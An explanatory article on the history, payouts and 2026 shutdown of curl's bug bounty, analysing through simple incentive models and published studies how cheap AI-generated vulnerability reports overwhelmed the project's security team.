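# Why cash rewards attracted AI-generated reports to curl's bug bounty

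## What was curl's bug bounty, and how did it pay?

curl is a free, open-source program for moving data to and from servers over the internet. Someone types a command with a web address after it, and curl fetches the page or file, or uploads one. Daniel Stenberg leads the project, whose developers also maintain libcurl, a library: ready-made code that other programmers build into their own products so that those products can make network transfers too. From April 2019 to January 2026 the project ran a bug bounty, a standing offer of money to outsiders who report real security flaws. Stenberg ended it because, in his view, the money drew worthless reports, many of them the work of AI.

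Billions of devices use curl, according to It's FOSS's *cURL Gets Rid of Its Bug Bounty Program Over AI Slop Overrun* (2026). A flaw in libcurl remains in every product that contains the affected version until the product's maker ships an update. Many transfers carry passwords or other credentials, and a mistake in handling them or in verifying the server's identity can expose them to a stranger. Other mistakes corrupt memory. In October 2023, for example, the project disclosed that curl could write past the end of its allotted memory when it connected through a certain type of proxy, an intermediary server.

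### Vulnerabilities, plain bugs and severity

A vulnerability is a bug that an attacker could use to do harm. The curl team calls any other defect "just a bug", and deciding which of the two a defect is can take some debate. Under curl's current vulnerability disclosure policy, a small memory leak is not a vulnerability, because long-running programs have to cope with growing memory use anyway. A crash that a malicious server can trigger is usually not one either, since such a server could already cause similar trouble by stalling or sending enormous amounts of data. Triage means reading a report, testing its claims and deciding whether it describes a vulnerability, a plain bug or neither.

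The team gives each vulnerability one of four severity grades:

- LOW: the flaw is very hard or unlikely to exploit, perhaps because it depends on exact timing or rarely used options.
- MEDIUM: the flaw is easier to exploit, but something else usually has to go wrong before it becomes serious.
- HIGH: the flaw is serious in itself and not hard to exploit.
- CRITICAL: an attacker with no account on a machine can easily take it over from a distance, in a common configuration and without any action by the user.

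Each confirmed vulnerability also receives a CVE, a number in a public catalogue that lets software makers and administrators refer to the same flaw. The curl project is authorized to issue its own CVE numbers, and it usually credits the finder by name in the advisory it publishes with each one.

### From BountyGraph to HackerOne

For roughly its first twenty years, curl had no bounty of its own. People who found a flaw could apply to the Internet Bug Bounty, a fund that rewarded people for finding flaws in widely used open-source software. In *More curl bug bounty*, a September 2018 post on his blog daniel.haxx.se, Stenberg objected that the fund paid only for critical flaws and that researchers could not easily tell it covered curl.

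His alternative was a programme on BountyGraph, a new site where companies could donate to a project's reward fund. The curl fund started with 500 USD, and within hours the file-storage company Dropbox added 32,768 USD. In *bug bounty reward amounts*, a message to curl's mailing list, Stenberg (2018) then proposed rewards of up to 500 USD for a LOW flaw, 1,000 USD for MEDIUM, 5,000 USD for HIGH and 10,000 USD for CRITICAL. He reasoned that curl had been seeing around ten vulnerabilities a year, most of them LOW or MEDIUM. If the bounty doubled that number and every flaw was MEDIUM, the fund would pay out 20,000 USD in a year and could still afford one CRITICAL flaw. But BountyGraph struggled to persuade companies to fund its programmes and decided to close. By November, curl was again without a bounty programme, as Stenberg (2018) told the same list in *to bounty or not to bounty*.

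In April 2019 the project tried again on HackerOne, a commercial platform where security researchers send reports to organisations. In *curl + hackerone = TRUE*, on daniel.haxx.se, Stenberg announced rewards of up to 500 USD for vulnerabilities rated LOW, 1,000 USD for MEDIUM, 1,500 USD for HIGH and 2,000 USD for CRITICAL.

Stenberg argued that projects compete for security researchers' time, and that one that helps them make a living has a better chance of getting their attention. Finding a flaw can also take a lot of work, with no guarantee of success, and he wanted fewer people to give up before they found anything. He conceded that it was odd to pay the people who find mistakes but not those who write the code or the fixes. The project would have liked to pay everyone, but sponsors seemed willing to fund a bounty, while a general fund for contributors would be harder to fill and to share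 out fairly.

The bounty covered only released versions of curl, so that developers could experiment and make mistakes in unfinished code. Stenberg knew that someone could find a flaw in unfinished code, keep quiet until it shipped, and then claim the reward. He decided to trust that this would not become common.

Payments started well below the advertised maximums. curl's table of published vulnerabilities lists a 200 USD reward for a HIGH flaw in June 2019. The money came from donations, and nobody knew how many claims would arrive. A year later the largest reward so far was 700 USD, and someone pointed out to Stenberg that Apple had just paid a researcher 100,000 USD. He replied in *bug-bounty reward amounts in curl*, on daniel.haxx.se, that donations now far exceeded payouts, so the team would raise the amounts. He hoped eventually to pay more than 1,000 USD for even the least serious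 flaws. Rewards for LOW flaws never reached that level and were still about 500 USD when the bounty ended.

### Who paid from 2021

In September 2021 HackerOne relaunched the Internet Bug Bounty with a new source of money. Companies that ran their own bounties on the platform could put 1 to 10 percent of their bounty spending into a common pool, which would reward people for finding flaws in the open-source software the companies all relied on. HackerOne (2021) named Elastic, Facebook, Figma, GitHub, Shopify and TikTok among the partners, and curl among the projects. The finder received 80 percent of each payment, and the project that fixed the flaw received 20 percent.

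Stenberg was sceptical at first. By his account, the old fund had paid some small bounties for two or three curl flaws, and a well-known company that had promised to contribute to the 2019 programme never did. He wrote in *curl joins the reborn IBB bug-bounty program* (2021), on daniel.haxx.se, that he was persuaded because curl's security team would remain the only judge of what counted as a vulnerability, and the fund would come in mostly at the end, to set and pay the reward. The project also no longer had to find the reward money itself, and its 20 percent share brought in money for every flaw the fund paid for.

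Rewards rose at once. The table below uses the awards that curl lists for flaws of MEDIUM severity and above.

| Flaws published | Source of the money | MEDIUM award (USD) | HIGH award (USD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Donations to curl | 200–250 | 200 |
| 2020 | Donations to curl | 400–900 | no HIGH flaws |
| January to September 2021 | Donations to curl | 700–1,500 | 2,000 |
| 2022 to May 2023 | Internet Bug Bounty | 2,400 | no HIGH flaws |
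| September 2023 to January 2026 | Internet Bug Bounty | 2,540 | 4,660 |

No CRITICAL flaw was found during the period. In its 2025 bounty rules, curl listed 2,500 USD as the typical reward for a MEDIUM flaw and promised to top up the fund's payments if they ever fell far below what the project considered acceptable.

### From report to payment

A HackerOne user called anonymous237 reported one of the last flaws to earn a reward. curl could leak a bearer token, a string of characters that gives whoever holds it access to a service. If a program used curl to send such a token to a web server, and that server redirected the transfer to another kind of server, such as a mail server, curl might wrongly pass the token to the new host. curl's record of the flaw, CVE-2025-14524, grades it LOW and lists dozens of affected releases, from 7.33.0 to 8.17.0.

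Stenberg (2025), in *From suspicion to published curl CVE*, described the stages that a successful report went through:

1. The reporter filed the suspected flaw on curl's HackerOne page, where only the reporter and the curl security team, seven experienced maintainers, could see it.
2. The team triaged the report. It dismissed most reports at this point and moved plain bugs to the public bug tracker. If a report seemed to have merit, team members questioned the reporter and tried to reproduce the problem.
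3. If the team accepted the report as a vulnerability, it worked out with the reporter what triggered the flaw, how severe it was and what a first patch might look like.
4. For a LOW or MEDIUM flaw, the developers proposed the fix in public without mentioning security. For a HIGH or CRITICAL one, they kept the fix private until about 48 hours before the next release.
5. The team wrote an advisory, reserved a CVE number and, about a week before the release, warned the makers of open-source operating systems.
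6. On release day the project published the new version, the advisory and the original report.
7. The reporter could then ask the Internet Bug Bounty for the reward.

For the leaking token, Stenberg wrote the fix, the project shipped it in version 8.18.0 in January 2026, and the award was 505 USD.

Finders could therefore be paid only after the team had confirmed the flaw, fixed it and publicly disclosed it. curl normally put out a release every eight weeks, so a finder could wait up to that long even if the team confirmed the flaw quickly. After publication, the finder had twelve months to claim the reward. A report that failed triage earned nothing, regardless of its length or how much work had gone into it.

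Under curl's rules, "everyone and anyone" who reported a new security problem in a released version could ask for a bounty. Reporters did not need a track record, a qualification or a deposit, and they could use a pseudonym such as anonymous237. The bounty did not cover flaws in curl's websites or documentation, in other people's libraries, or in experimental features that users had to switch on themselves. Nobody could claim a bounty for a security audit that someone had already paid for. The security team could refuse any payout, and there was no appeal.

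### What the programme achieved

By October 2024 the project had received 477 reports, according to Stenberg's *curl bug-bounty stats* (2024) on daniel.haxx.se. The team had confirmed 73 of them, about 15 percent, as vulnerabilities. Another 92 described plain bugs, 311 described neither, and one was still under assessment. Because some finders had declined the money, the project had paid rewards for only 69 of the vulnerabilities, totaling 84,260 USD, or about 1,220 USD each on average.

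Those rewards went to only 27 people. The top five found 44 of the 69 rewarded flaws and received about 69 percent of the money. The most successful, Harry Sintonen, earned 29,620 USD for 25 flaws. According to Stenberg, the best finders knew the network protocols, curl's design and its source code, and looked for places where the three did not match. At that point he called the bounty "an absolute and undisputed success".

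In *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, on daniel.haxx.se, Stenberg reported that the programme ended with 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and over 100,000 USD paid in rewards. He credited it with making curl better, but it is harder to say how many of the 87 would have been found without the money. The average was about thirteen a year, compared with the roughly ten a year Stenberg had counted before the bounty began, but over the same years the code grew and, in his view, the developers got better at avoiding serious mistakes.

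The Stack, a technology news site, reported a much smaller figure of 16,300 USD in payments since April 2019, taken from curl's profile page on HackerOne. The Internet Bug Bounty accounts for nearly all of the difference. Finders claimed its rewards through a separate HackerOne programme, and the curl profile evidently leaves them out. When the fund took over in September 2021, Stenberg put curl's own payments up to then at "almost 17,000 USD", close to what the profile shows for the bounty's whole life. In curl's table, the awards for MEDIUM and HIGH flaws alone published after that month add up to 66,060 USD, four times the profile's total.

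*Top reports from curl program at HackerOne*, a public list of individual reports, supports the same conclusion, though less clearly. It lists 0 USD for the HIGH flaw of October 2023, for which curl records an award of 4,660 USD, but it also lists 0 USD for a few flaws that curl paid for itself before 2021. The difference of a few hundred dollars between 16,300 and "almost 17,000" may come from rounding or from payments made outside the platform. By these figures, the Internet Bug Bounty paid more than 80,000 USD of the total, and curl's own donors paid the rest.

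## What reasons did Daniel Stenberg give for ending the payments?

Stenberg knew that the money drew weak reports long before he ended the bounty. In October 2024, when he still considered the programme a success, he wrote on daniel.haxx.se that a project offering rewards will naturally get "luck-seekers trying to earn a few bucks the easy route". Some of them ran automatic scanners against curl's website, which the bounty did not cover, and insisted that the results deserved payment. He found this tolerable because the team could usually dismiss a bad report within minutes. He worried more about long, well-presented reports that turned out to be wrong.

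### The July 2025 proposal

By the following summer, Stenberg no longer found it tolerable. In *Death by a thousand slops* (Stenberg, 2025), he asked on 14 July whether curl should drop the reward. He called AI-written reports "AI slop" when they looked plausible but described problems that did not exist. He estimated that about 20 percent of the year's submissions were AI slop and that only about 5 percent had turned out to be genuine vulnerabilities. He also complained of "human slop", reports that were just as bad but did not obviously come from an AI tool, though the team often suspected they did. He wanted to reduce the temptation to send poor reports, "be it with AI or without AI".

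Stenberg expected that ending the payments would lead fewer people to put random questions to an AI tool in the hope of earning something, but that some highly skilled professionals would also lose interest. He wondered whether the project would have to accept that. He also doubted that the change would be enough. Many of the people who sent bad reports seemed to believe they were helping, because they had trusted the marketing of AI companies, and they might carry on without the money. He gave the team the rest of 2025 to think it over.

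Stenberg raised the question on curl's mailing list the same day. Patrick Monnerat (2025), in *Re: rethink the bug-bounty?*, suggested leaving HackerOne, which he thought advertised the bounty too much, and going back to receiving reports by email. Monnerat had himself earned 7,300 USD from the bounty for reporting four flaws. That evening Stenberg replied that the team had more or less agreed to wait a few months. He added that perhaps the bounty had served its purpose and the project should abandon it to remove the incentive for "sloppers". In that case, curl would have no reason to stay on HackerOne either.

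In August, Stenberg looked into leaving HackerOne while keeping the rewards. He told the list in *A future off HackerOne?* (Stenberg, 2025) that he had asked the Internet Bug Bounty whether curl could remain in the programme if it left, but the fund had not yet answered.

In *[Daniel's week] November 21, 2025*, one of his weekly emails about his work, Stenberg wrote that curl had received more reports than in any earlier year and that the share confirmed as vulnerabilities was the lowest in many years. "This is not working", Stenberg (2025) wrote on the social network Mastodon before the end of the year.

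### The pull request of 14 January 2026

On 14 January 2026 Stenberg opened a pull request, a proposed change to a project's files that others can discuss before a maintainer accepts it. The Register's *Curl shutters bug bounty program to remove incentive for submitting AI slop* (2026) gave the pull request's title as "BUG-BOUNTY.md: we stop the bug-bounty end of Jan 2026". BUG-BOUNTY.md set out the bounty's rules. Stenberg proposed replacing its text, which was 93 lines long in curl 8.18.0, with a few sentences.

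Neowin's *Beloved tool, cURL is shutting down its bug bounty over AI slop* (2026) printed the draft, which said that curl had a bounty until the end of January 2026 and that "It is no more". The project would not pay for reports or help researchers get rewards for curl flaws from anyone else. It had "concluded the hard way" that the prospect of a reward tempts people too much to hunt for faults and even invent them "in bad faith", which leaves the team overloaded and abused. The draft added that the project still valued valid reports.

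The wording changed over the following weeks. TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* (2026) quotes a draft with "no longer offers", where the draft Neowin quoted has "does not anymore offer". The phrase "concluded the hard way" was gone by the start of February, when a forum user posted the text of curl's document. The version in curl 8.19.0, the next release, also omits the opening lines about the past and has the heading "No curl bug bounty".

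These edits turned a lesson from curl's experience into a general claim about bug bounties, which one project's experience could not support. Stenberg acknowledged in January that the open-source projects Ruby, Node and Rails also paid bounties without a comparable rise in reports. No version of the text mentions AI.

Two days after opening the pull request, he wrote in *[Daniel's week] January 16, 2026* that its main goal was to remove the incentive to send in bad and poorly researched reports, "AI generated or not". The week had begun with seven reports in sixteen hours. Some described real bugs, but none described a vulnerability. The project had already received twenty reports that year.

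News sites covered the decision before Stenberg had published his full reasons or accepted the change into curl's files. He told heise online that the change was technically still a proposal but was going to happen (*curl: Project ends bug bounty program*). Some users objected that he was treating a symptom and giving up an important means of keeping curl secure. *Overrun with AI slop, cURL scraps bug bounties* (Goodin, 2026) reports that Stenberg largely agreed but saw little choice. He said that a small project could not change how people used their "slop machines" and had to protect its survival and its members' mental health.

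### The announcement of 26 January

Stenberg gave his full explanation on 26 January, in a long post on daniel.haxx.se that he linked to in a mailing list message, *The curl bug-bounty ends on January 31, 2026* (Stenberg, 2026). He wrote that the decline began in the second half of 2024 and blamed three trends.

Stenberg's first reason was AI slop, which wasted the team's time and took what he called a serious mental toll. He also thought that reports had become worse even when they were not obviously AI slop, "presumably because they too were actually misled by AI", with the signs better hidden. Third, he had the feeling that more and more reporters tried hard to turn whatever they had found into a critical vulnerability and argued for it at great length, but rarely wrote a fix or helped to improve curl over time. He gave no figures for this trend.

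He then announced that curl would stop paying for security reports, whatever the severity of the flaw. It would also stop recommending HackerOne, partly to make the change obvious, and would direct reporters to the private reporting feature of GitHub, which hosts curl's code. The project would continue to ban and publicly ridicule anyone who submitted AI slop. Since it was already doing that, ending the payments was the main new attempt to change what people sent. The bounty stayed open until 31 January.

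### The argument and its weak points

Stenberg never set his case out in numbered steps, but his posts and talks from these months add up to this argument:

1. A reward attracts people who want money as well as people who have found a flaw.
2. AI tools let anyone produce a plausible report at almost no cost, and a reporter who turns out to be wrong loses very little.
3. The team still has to check every report, so a growing number of bad ones uses up its time and morale.
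4. The project cannot change the AI tools or the people who misuse them, and bans and ridicule have not stopped the bad reports. It can, however, take away the reward.
5. The best researchers will report real flaws even if nobody pays them.

Ending the payments should therefore prevent many bad reports at the cost of few good ones.

The first step depends on what motivates reporters, which Stenberg could only infer. In the announcement, he wrote that "we suspect" money is a big part of the explanation. In *Open Source Security in spite of AI*, his slides for a talk at FOSDEM, an open-source conference in Brussels, Stenberg (2026) listed money alongside two honest mistakes: many reporters think they really have found something, and people believe that AI tools can do this work.

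That is hard to reconcile with the words "in bad faith" in BUG-BOUNTY.md. The week he drafted them, Stenberg had a long discussion with someone whose AI-generated report he had publicly mocked. The person accused him of ruining their professional life. He thought this was an exaggeration, since he knew the person only by an alias. But he told his readers that the exchange reminded him that such reporters are often ordinary people with a mistaken belief, who might learn from the experience.

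The argument could hold even if reporters were acting in good faith. Someone who honestly trusted an AI tool's findings may have pointed it at curl only because curl offered a prize. But someone who believed they were doing curl a favour would still have a reason to report without the money. How much ending the payments would help therefore depended on how many reporters were of each kind, and Stenberg had no count.

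Stenberg could also only guess whether skilled reporters would stay without payment. In July he had expected to lose some skilled professionals. In January he believed that the most valued reporters would stay, although in his weekly email he corrected "believe" to "hope really". Joshua Rogers, a researcher who had used AI tools to find many real bugs in curl, agreed with the decision. He said in Elektroniktidningen's *cURL removes bug bounties* (2026) that the real incentive to find a vulnerability in curl is fame, not a few hundred or a few thousand dollars, but he accepted that others might see it differently. A few people had done most of the work, so curl could suffer if even one or two of its five most successful finders looked elsewhere.

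### Did AI slop alone end the bounty?

The confirmed rate, the share of submitted reports that the curl team accepts as vulnerabilities, had been above 15 percent in earlier years but fell below 5 percent from the start of 2025, according to Stenberg's announcement. *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) reports that he described the drop at FOSDEM as going from one report in six to one in 20 or 30. The table compares these figures with two running totals, one from October 2024 and one that Stenberg (2025) posted on Mastodon in April 2025.

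| Date of the figures | Reports they cover | Confirmed vulnerabilities | Reports labelled AI slop |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | All since April 2019 | 73 of 477 (15%) | No figure |
| April 2025 | All since April 2019 | 78 of 520 (15%) | 11 of 520 (2%) |
| July 2025 | 2025 so far | About 5% | About 20% |
| January 2026 | Since the start of 2025 | Below 5% | No figure |
| February 2026 | Recent reports | 1 in 20 to 1 in 30 | 30–70% |

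The April total covers six years, which obscures a lower recent rate of confirmed reports. Between October and April the project received 43 reports and confirmed five more vulnerabilities, a rate of about 12 percent. When Stenberg posted the April total, the last report that the team confirmed had arrived 90 days earlier.

A confirmed rate can fall because more bad reports arrive or because researchers find fewer real flaws. Both seem to have happened, at different times. Reports to curl rose modestly, from about seven a month up to October 2024 to about two a week, or just under nine a month, in the first half of 2025. The fifty-odd reports from that half-year would have contained about eight vulnerabilities at the old rate, but at 5 percent they contained about three. Most of the early drop therefore came from a shortage of real findings, though with numbers this small some of it may be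 chance. Stenberg suggested in the announcement that the shortage may have arisen because researchers had found the easiest flaws during the bounty's first five years.

The surge in reports came later in the year. curl received seven in one week of November, six in the December week covered by *[Daniel's week] December 13, 2025*, and nine in the week covered by *[Daniel's week] December 27, 2025*. Another seven arrived within sixteen hours in January. Stenberg mentioned a confirmed vulnerability in only two of these 29 reports. Researchers were again finding real flaws at close to the old pace of about one a month, and the bounty's total rose from 81 in July to 87 when it ended. This time the share of valid reports stayed low because the number of bad ones was growing.

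By the team's own labels, AI slop accounts for only part of those bad reports. If about 5 percent of submissions in July 2025 were vulnerabilities and 20 percent were AI slop, the remaining 75 percent were neither. Some of these described ordinary bugs, which had made up about a fifth of reports over the bounty's life. If that share held, more than half of all submissions were worthless but not labeled AI slop. Worthless reports also predated the AI ones. They already made up about 65 percent of all submissions by October 2024, and six months later the team had labeled only 11 reports in the bounty's history as AI slop.

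The label may miss many reports that involved AI, however. If Stenberg was right that AI had misled many of the other reporters too, it played a part in far more than a fifth of the submissions. His later estimate of 30 to 70 percent allows for that, but it means AI slop could have been anything from a minority of reports to a clear majority, and he said the exact rate was hard to assess. By late December he thought reporters "almost always" used AI.

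Earlier that month Stenberg noted that AI-powered tools had found all three of the vulnerabilities then awaiting publication, and he told Elektroniktidningen that he knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to corrections. He thought the worst reports came from people who asked an AI tool for a flaw without caring about or understanding the answer. He wrote in his slides, "Not really about AI, but the abuse". After the conference, Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] February 6, 2026* repeated that people who used AI in this way were the main cause of the problem.

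AI slop was thus the most visible part of a wider problem, and AI probably contributed to much of the rest. But Stenberg removed the reward for everyone, including people who had written bad reports by hand and people who had used AI well.

### How sure was he?

When a Mastodon user doubted that ending the payments would stop the flow of bad reports, Stenberg answered that "Nothing can stop it", but that removing a strong incentive might slow it down. In the announcement he acknowledged a "non-zero risk that our guesses are wrong", meaning that reports might keep arriving at the same pace. The project would then take further steps, but he preferred not to plan them for a problem that might never arise. For example, he rejected an entry fee for reporters but conceded that curl might need one later.

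In April, Stenberg (2026) recalled in *High-Quality Chaos* that the team could only speculate about whether ending the bounty would be enough. In the announcement, he had left open the possibility of bringing the payments back, writing "We never say never" and promising to tell people if the team changed its mind.

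## Why does a reward for real flaws attract false reports?

curl never paid for a false report. The security team had to confirm a flaw before its finder could earn anything, so an invented vulnerability should have been worthless to the person who sent it. Stenberg nevertheless blamed the reward for drawing such reports. He could be right, because many reporters do not know whether their findings are real. For them, sending a report is like buying a lottery ticket, and the price of the ticket is the work that goes into the report.

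### When is a report worth sending?

A simple model shows how much that price matters. Let p be the chance that the team accepts a report as a vulnerability, R the reward for an accepted report, c the cost of producing the report, and k the penalty for a rejected one. The reporter always pays c, receives R with probability p, and suffers k with probability 1 − p. On average, sending the report pays off when

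p × R > c + (1 − p) × k

Collecting the terms that contain p gives p × (R + k) > c + k. The break-even chance, meaning the lowest chance of acceptance at which a report is worth sending, is therefore

(c + k) / (R + k)

If rejection carries no penalty, this is simply c divided by R.

In its last bounty rules, curl gave 2,500 USD as the typical reward for a MEDIUM flaw. As an illustration, suppose that a reporter values an hour at 50 USD and that k is zero. Ten hours of reading code and testing a suspected flaw then cost 500 USD, so the report is worth sending only if its chance of acceptance is above 20 percent. Five minutes with a chatbot cost about 4 USD, which lowers the break-even chance to about 0.17 percent, or one in 600.

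The table repeats the calculation for the other severity grades. It uses curl's awards of 505 USD for a LOW flaw and 4,660 USD for a HIGH one. For a CRITICAL flaw, it uses 10,000 USD, the maximum award Stenberg stated at FOSDEM.

| Severity | Reward (USD) | Break-even chance, ten hours of work | Break-even chance, five minutes with a chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOW | 505 | 99% | 0.8% (1 in 120) |
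| MEDIUM | 2,500 | 20% | 0.17% (1 in 600) |
| HIGH | 4,660 | 11% | 0.09% (1 in 1,100) |
| CRITICAL | 10,000 | 5% | 0.04% (1 in 2,400) |

The reward barely changed in the years when the reports got worse. In 2023 the award for a MEDIUM flaw rose from 2,400 to 2,540 USD, which lowers the break-even chance for ten hours of work by about one percentage point. Cutting the work from ten hours to five minutes divides the break-even chance by 120. To bring it back to 20 percent, curl would have had to reduce the award to about 21 USD.

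The bounty gave people a reason to submit reports on the chance of being paid, and chatbots removed the work that had put most of them off. Stenberg said in his FOSDEM talk that anyone can now ask an AI tool for a security problem: "Ask it to make it sound really horrible, and it will do that." Reporters lost nothing by claiming the top grade, and Stenberg thought the 10,000 USD, which he called a "pipe dream", explained why every report arrived labelled critical.

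### Why would a reporter skip the checking?

Bounty programmes had trouble with invalid reports long before chatbots. *Banishing Misaligned Incentives for Validating Reports in Bug-Bounty Platforms* (Laszka, Zhao and Grossklags, 2016) cites HackerOne's figure that 54 percent of submissions were invalid before the platform began to tackle the problem in 2015. At Bugcrowd, a competing platform, the share in public programmes was 34.5 percent between January 2013 and June 2015. These figures include spam and reports about things a programme did not cover, so they are not directly comparable with curl's. Most reports to Google's reward programmes also do not lead to any product bug, according to *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (2025).

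In a mathematical model by Laszka and colleagues, hackers divide their time between looking for possible flaws and checking whether the ones they have found are real. They discard findings they know are false and submit the rest, including any they haven't checked. A real flaw earns the bounty whether or not the finder checked it first, so time spent checking earns nothing extra. Without a policy against invalid reports, hackers in the model earn the most by not checking at all.

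The simpler model above gives the same result. A check that exposes a false report saves the sender only the penalty, so it is worth doing when (1 − p) × k exceeds the cost of the check. If one report in twenty is real and a check takes an hour of work valued at 50 USD, the penalty has to exceed about 53 USD. With no penalty, a sender who cares only about the money has no reason to do even a one-minute check.

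The organisation has to do the checking that reporters skip. In the equations of Laszka and colleagues, the cost of processing a report reduces the organisation's gains but does not affect the hacker's. The imbalance becomes extreme when reports take little time to produce. If each report had a break-even chance of one in 600 of identifying a real flaw, reporters would together spend 50 hours for every flaw they found. A team that needed just one hour per report would spend 600 hours, and Stenberg's own estimates were higher.

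These equations also imply that a smaller bounty does not raise the share of reports that are real if all hackers are equally accurate. Hackers search less, so real and false reports fall in the same proportion. Stenberg's plan could raise the confirmed rate only if careless reporters cared more about the money than skilled ones did.

Laszka and colleagues compared three ways of giving hackers a reason to check their findings. An organisation can accept reports only from people with a high enough share of valid ones, limit how many reports each person may send, or deduct money for each invalid report. In a numerical example with two kinds of hacker, one worse at checking than the other, these policies improved the organisation's results by up to 31, 13 and 52 percent respectively. The percentages depend on invented inputs, such as the assumption that a fifth of all findings are real. The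 policies could also drive hackers away if the bounty was low. All three require the organisation to track who sent each report, which is difficult when people can change their names.

### Why did rejection cost so little?

HackerOne penalises bad reports. According to its help page *Reputation*, a new account starts with 100 points. It loses 5 if a programme closes a report as "Not Applicable", 10 if the report is marked as spam, and none if it is marked "Informative". The score cannot go below zero. The platform limits how many reports people with a low reputation can send, but anyone who opens another account starts again at 100.

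The reputation penalty matters most to experienced hackers, who are probably not the main source of invented flaws. A high reputation brings invitations to private bounty programmes, and it may also help with borderline reports. *From Reviewers' Lens* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared similar HackerOne reports with different outcomes and found that better-known reporters tended to do better. Stenberg called the penalty a mild threat to experienced users and mostly pointless for new ones, who could "just create a new account next week".

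He had the same complaint about bans. In May 2025 he announced that curl would instantly ban anyone who submitted AI slop, adding, "If we could, we would charge them for this waste of our time" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Two months later he described bans as toothless. A ban cannot deter someone who plans to send only one report, and for every person who left there seemed to be "a thousand more".

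Other projects had the same difficulty with newcomers. HackerOne lets a programme require a minimum "signal", a score based on a hacker's reports over the past year. People below the minimum can send only a few trial reports, according to HackerOne's *Signal Requirements*, and HackerOne specifies elsewhere that they get three in total across all the programmes whose minimum they miss. When the JavaScript project Node.js introduced a minimum, it let new researchers report as usual, so people with a bad record had good reason to open a new account. Node.js later blocked newcomers with no signal altogether, according to *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026).

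For most careless reporters, then, k was close to zero. To bring the break-even chance back to 20 percent for a five-minute report about a MEDIUM flaw, the penalty would have had to be as bad for the sender as losing about 620 USD. curl had no way to collect even a small fee.

### What did AI do to the quality of reports?

The effort behind a report used to help the team judge it. A long, detailed report with a working demonstration had probably taken someone days, and few people would spend days on a flaw they had made up. *The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026) models a similar problem in scientific publishing. In the model, researchers know more about the quality of their work than the journal editor does, but weaker researchers find ambitious work harder to produce, so ambition helps the editor tell stronger researchers from weaker ones. As AI makes work easier to produce, weaker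 researchers can more easily imitate stronger ones, and reviewers spend more of their limited time on poor work. Past a certain point, the amount of verified knowledge stops growing and may decline. This does not happen if the editor can observe quality directly.

curl received a clear example in May 2025. A reporter claimed to have found a new way to attack curl through HTTP/3, the latest version of the web's main protocol. The report came with a demonstration, a description of the test setup and output from a debugger, a tool that shows what a program is doing as it runs. But the function it blamed did not exist in curl, and the debugger session was fake. Stenberg admitted at FOSDEM that he had wasted far too much time on it.

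The best measurements come from ordinary bug reports, most of them unrelated to bounties. *Copilot or Culprit?* (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) examined 120,918 reports filed to 101 open-source projects between January 2024 and September 2026, and found signs of AI involvement in 3,000. About 51 percent of these were highly complete, compared with 34 percent of the others. The gap was still nearly nine percentage points among reports from the same project and quarter. Yet maintainers were no more likely to confirm the AI-involved reports as valid.

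When people used AI to reproduce a bug, the odds that maintainers would confirm the report were 2.25 times as high as when they did not. Using AI to write the report hardly changed the odds. Careful people may be more likely to reproduce a bug, so AI may not account for the whole difference. Maintainers also rejected 24 percent of the AI-generated demonstrations they assessed, compared with 5 percent of the others.

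The study is limited because it counts reporters who hid their use of AI as not having used it. Across all the reports, the more complete ones were still more likely to be valid, so detail is still of some use as a sign of quality. But better writing alone did not make a report more likely to be right.

Reports that take little effort to produce are not always false. Among the AI-involved reports on which maintainers reached a verdict, the valid share rose by almost five percentage points per quarter. The improvement at curl was sharper in the spring of 2026, and when someone asked what the project had done differently, Stenberg, posting as bagder, replied, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". In the model's terms, c stayed low while p rose. Checking has also become easier. In October, Stenberg wrote in *ignore the slop* that producing a demonstration of a flaw, which used to be complicated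 for reporters, now took "a prompt or two".

### Reporters who believed their own reports

People decide whether to send a report based on their estimate of p, which can be badly wrong. When Stenberg announced the instant bans in May 2025, he said that curl had not yet seen a single valid security report made with AI help. If the true chance was below one in 600 at the time, the expected reward did not justify even five minutes' work, and anyone who sent a report for the money was overestimating p.

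Stenberg thought that many people made this mistake in good faith. The tools' confident prose encourages it. *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (2026), a research survey, cites work by Kabir and colleagues in which readers consistently preferred AI-generated explanations for their clarity and structure, even when the explanations were wrong.

Asking a chatbot for a second opinion did not help much in 2025. Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-5, then a leading model, a set of published HackerOne reports and told it to judge them as an expert reviewer. It correctly accepted 91 percent of the valid reports but recognised only about 28 percent of the invalid ones. If those rates applied to curl, where about 5 percent of reports were then real, GPT-5 would approve about 46 of the 50 real reports in every 1,000 and 689 of the 950 others. Its approval would raise the chance that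 a report was real from 5 percent to only about 6 percent, so a reporter who took it as confirmation would be far too confident.

Some people submit false reports out of greed and others out of mistaken confidence, and a smaller reward affects the two groups differently. If a report takes five minutes, a greedy reporter who knows that the chance of success is one in 200 will stop when the reward drops below about 830 USD. An overconfident reporter who puts the chance at one in two will continue until it drops below about 8 USD. Penalties also deter overconfident reporters less, because they don't expect to incur them.

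The model predicts that both will stop if there is no reward. But it leaves out the believer's wish to help, which could easily justify five minutes of work even if it might not justify days.

### Rewards other than money

An accepted report can improve a hacker's reputation as well as earn cash. Oyama and colleagues, who model how bounty rules affect companies and hackers, count both in a hacker's payoff. Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016) noted in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* that some programmes paid no money and relied on hackers' desire to build a reputation.

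The main unpaid reward at curl is public credit for a CVE. Joshua Rogers considered this kind of fame the real incentive. A confirmed flaw in such widely used software is also good advertising for a company that sells a bug-finding tool. In March 2026, Stenberg told his newsletter's readers that three AI tools, Aisle, Zeropath and Codex Security, seemed to have found most of the problems they could find in curl's existing code.

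Hackers may not respond strongly to money. Oyama and colleagues cite research by Sridhar and Ng, who estimated from more than 3,800 monthly records from HackerOne programmes that bounty size had only a weak effect on the supply of reports. Sridhar and Ng concluded that hackers are mainly motivated by other things. This supports Stenberg's hope that skilled reporters would stay, but it also suggests that some careless ones would. The evidence is weak on both points because lowering a bounty is different from abolishing it.

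Projects without a bounty can also receive false reports. After Stenberg's FOSDEM talk, an audience member said their project had never offered one but had still seen a 600 percent increase in such reports.

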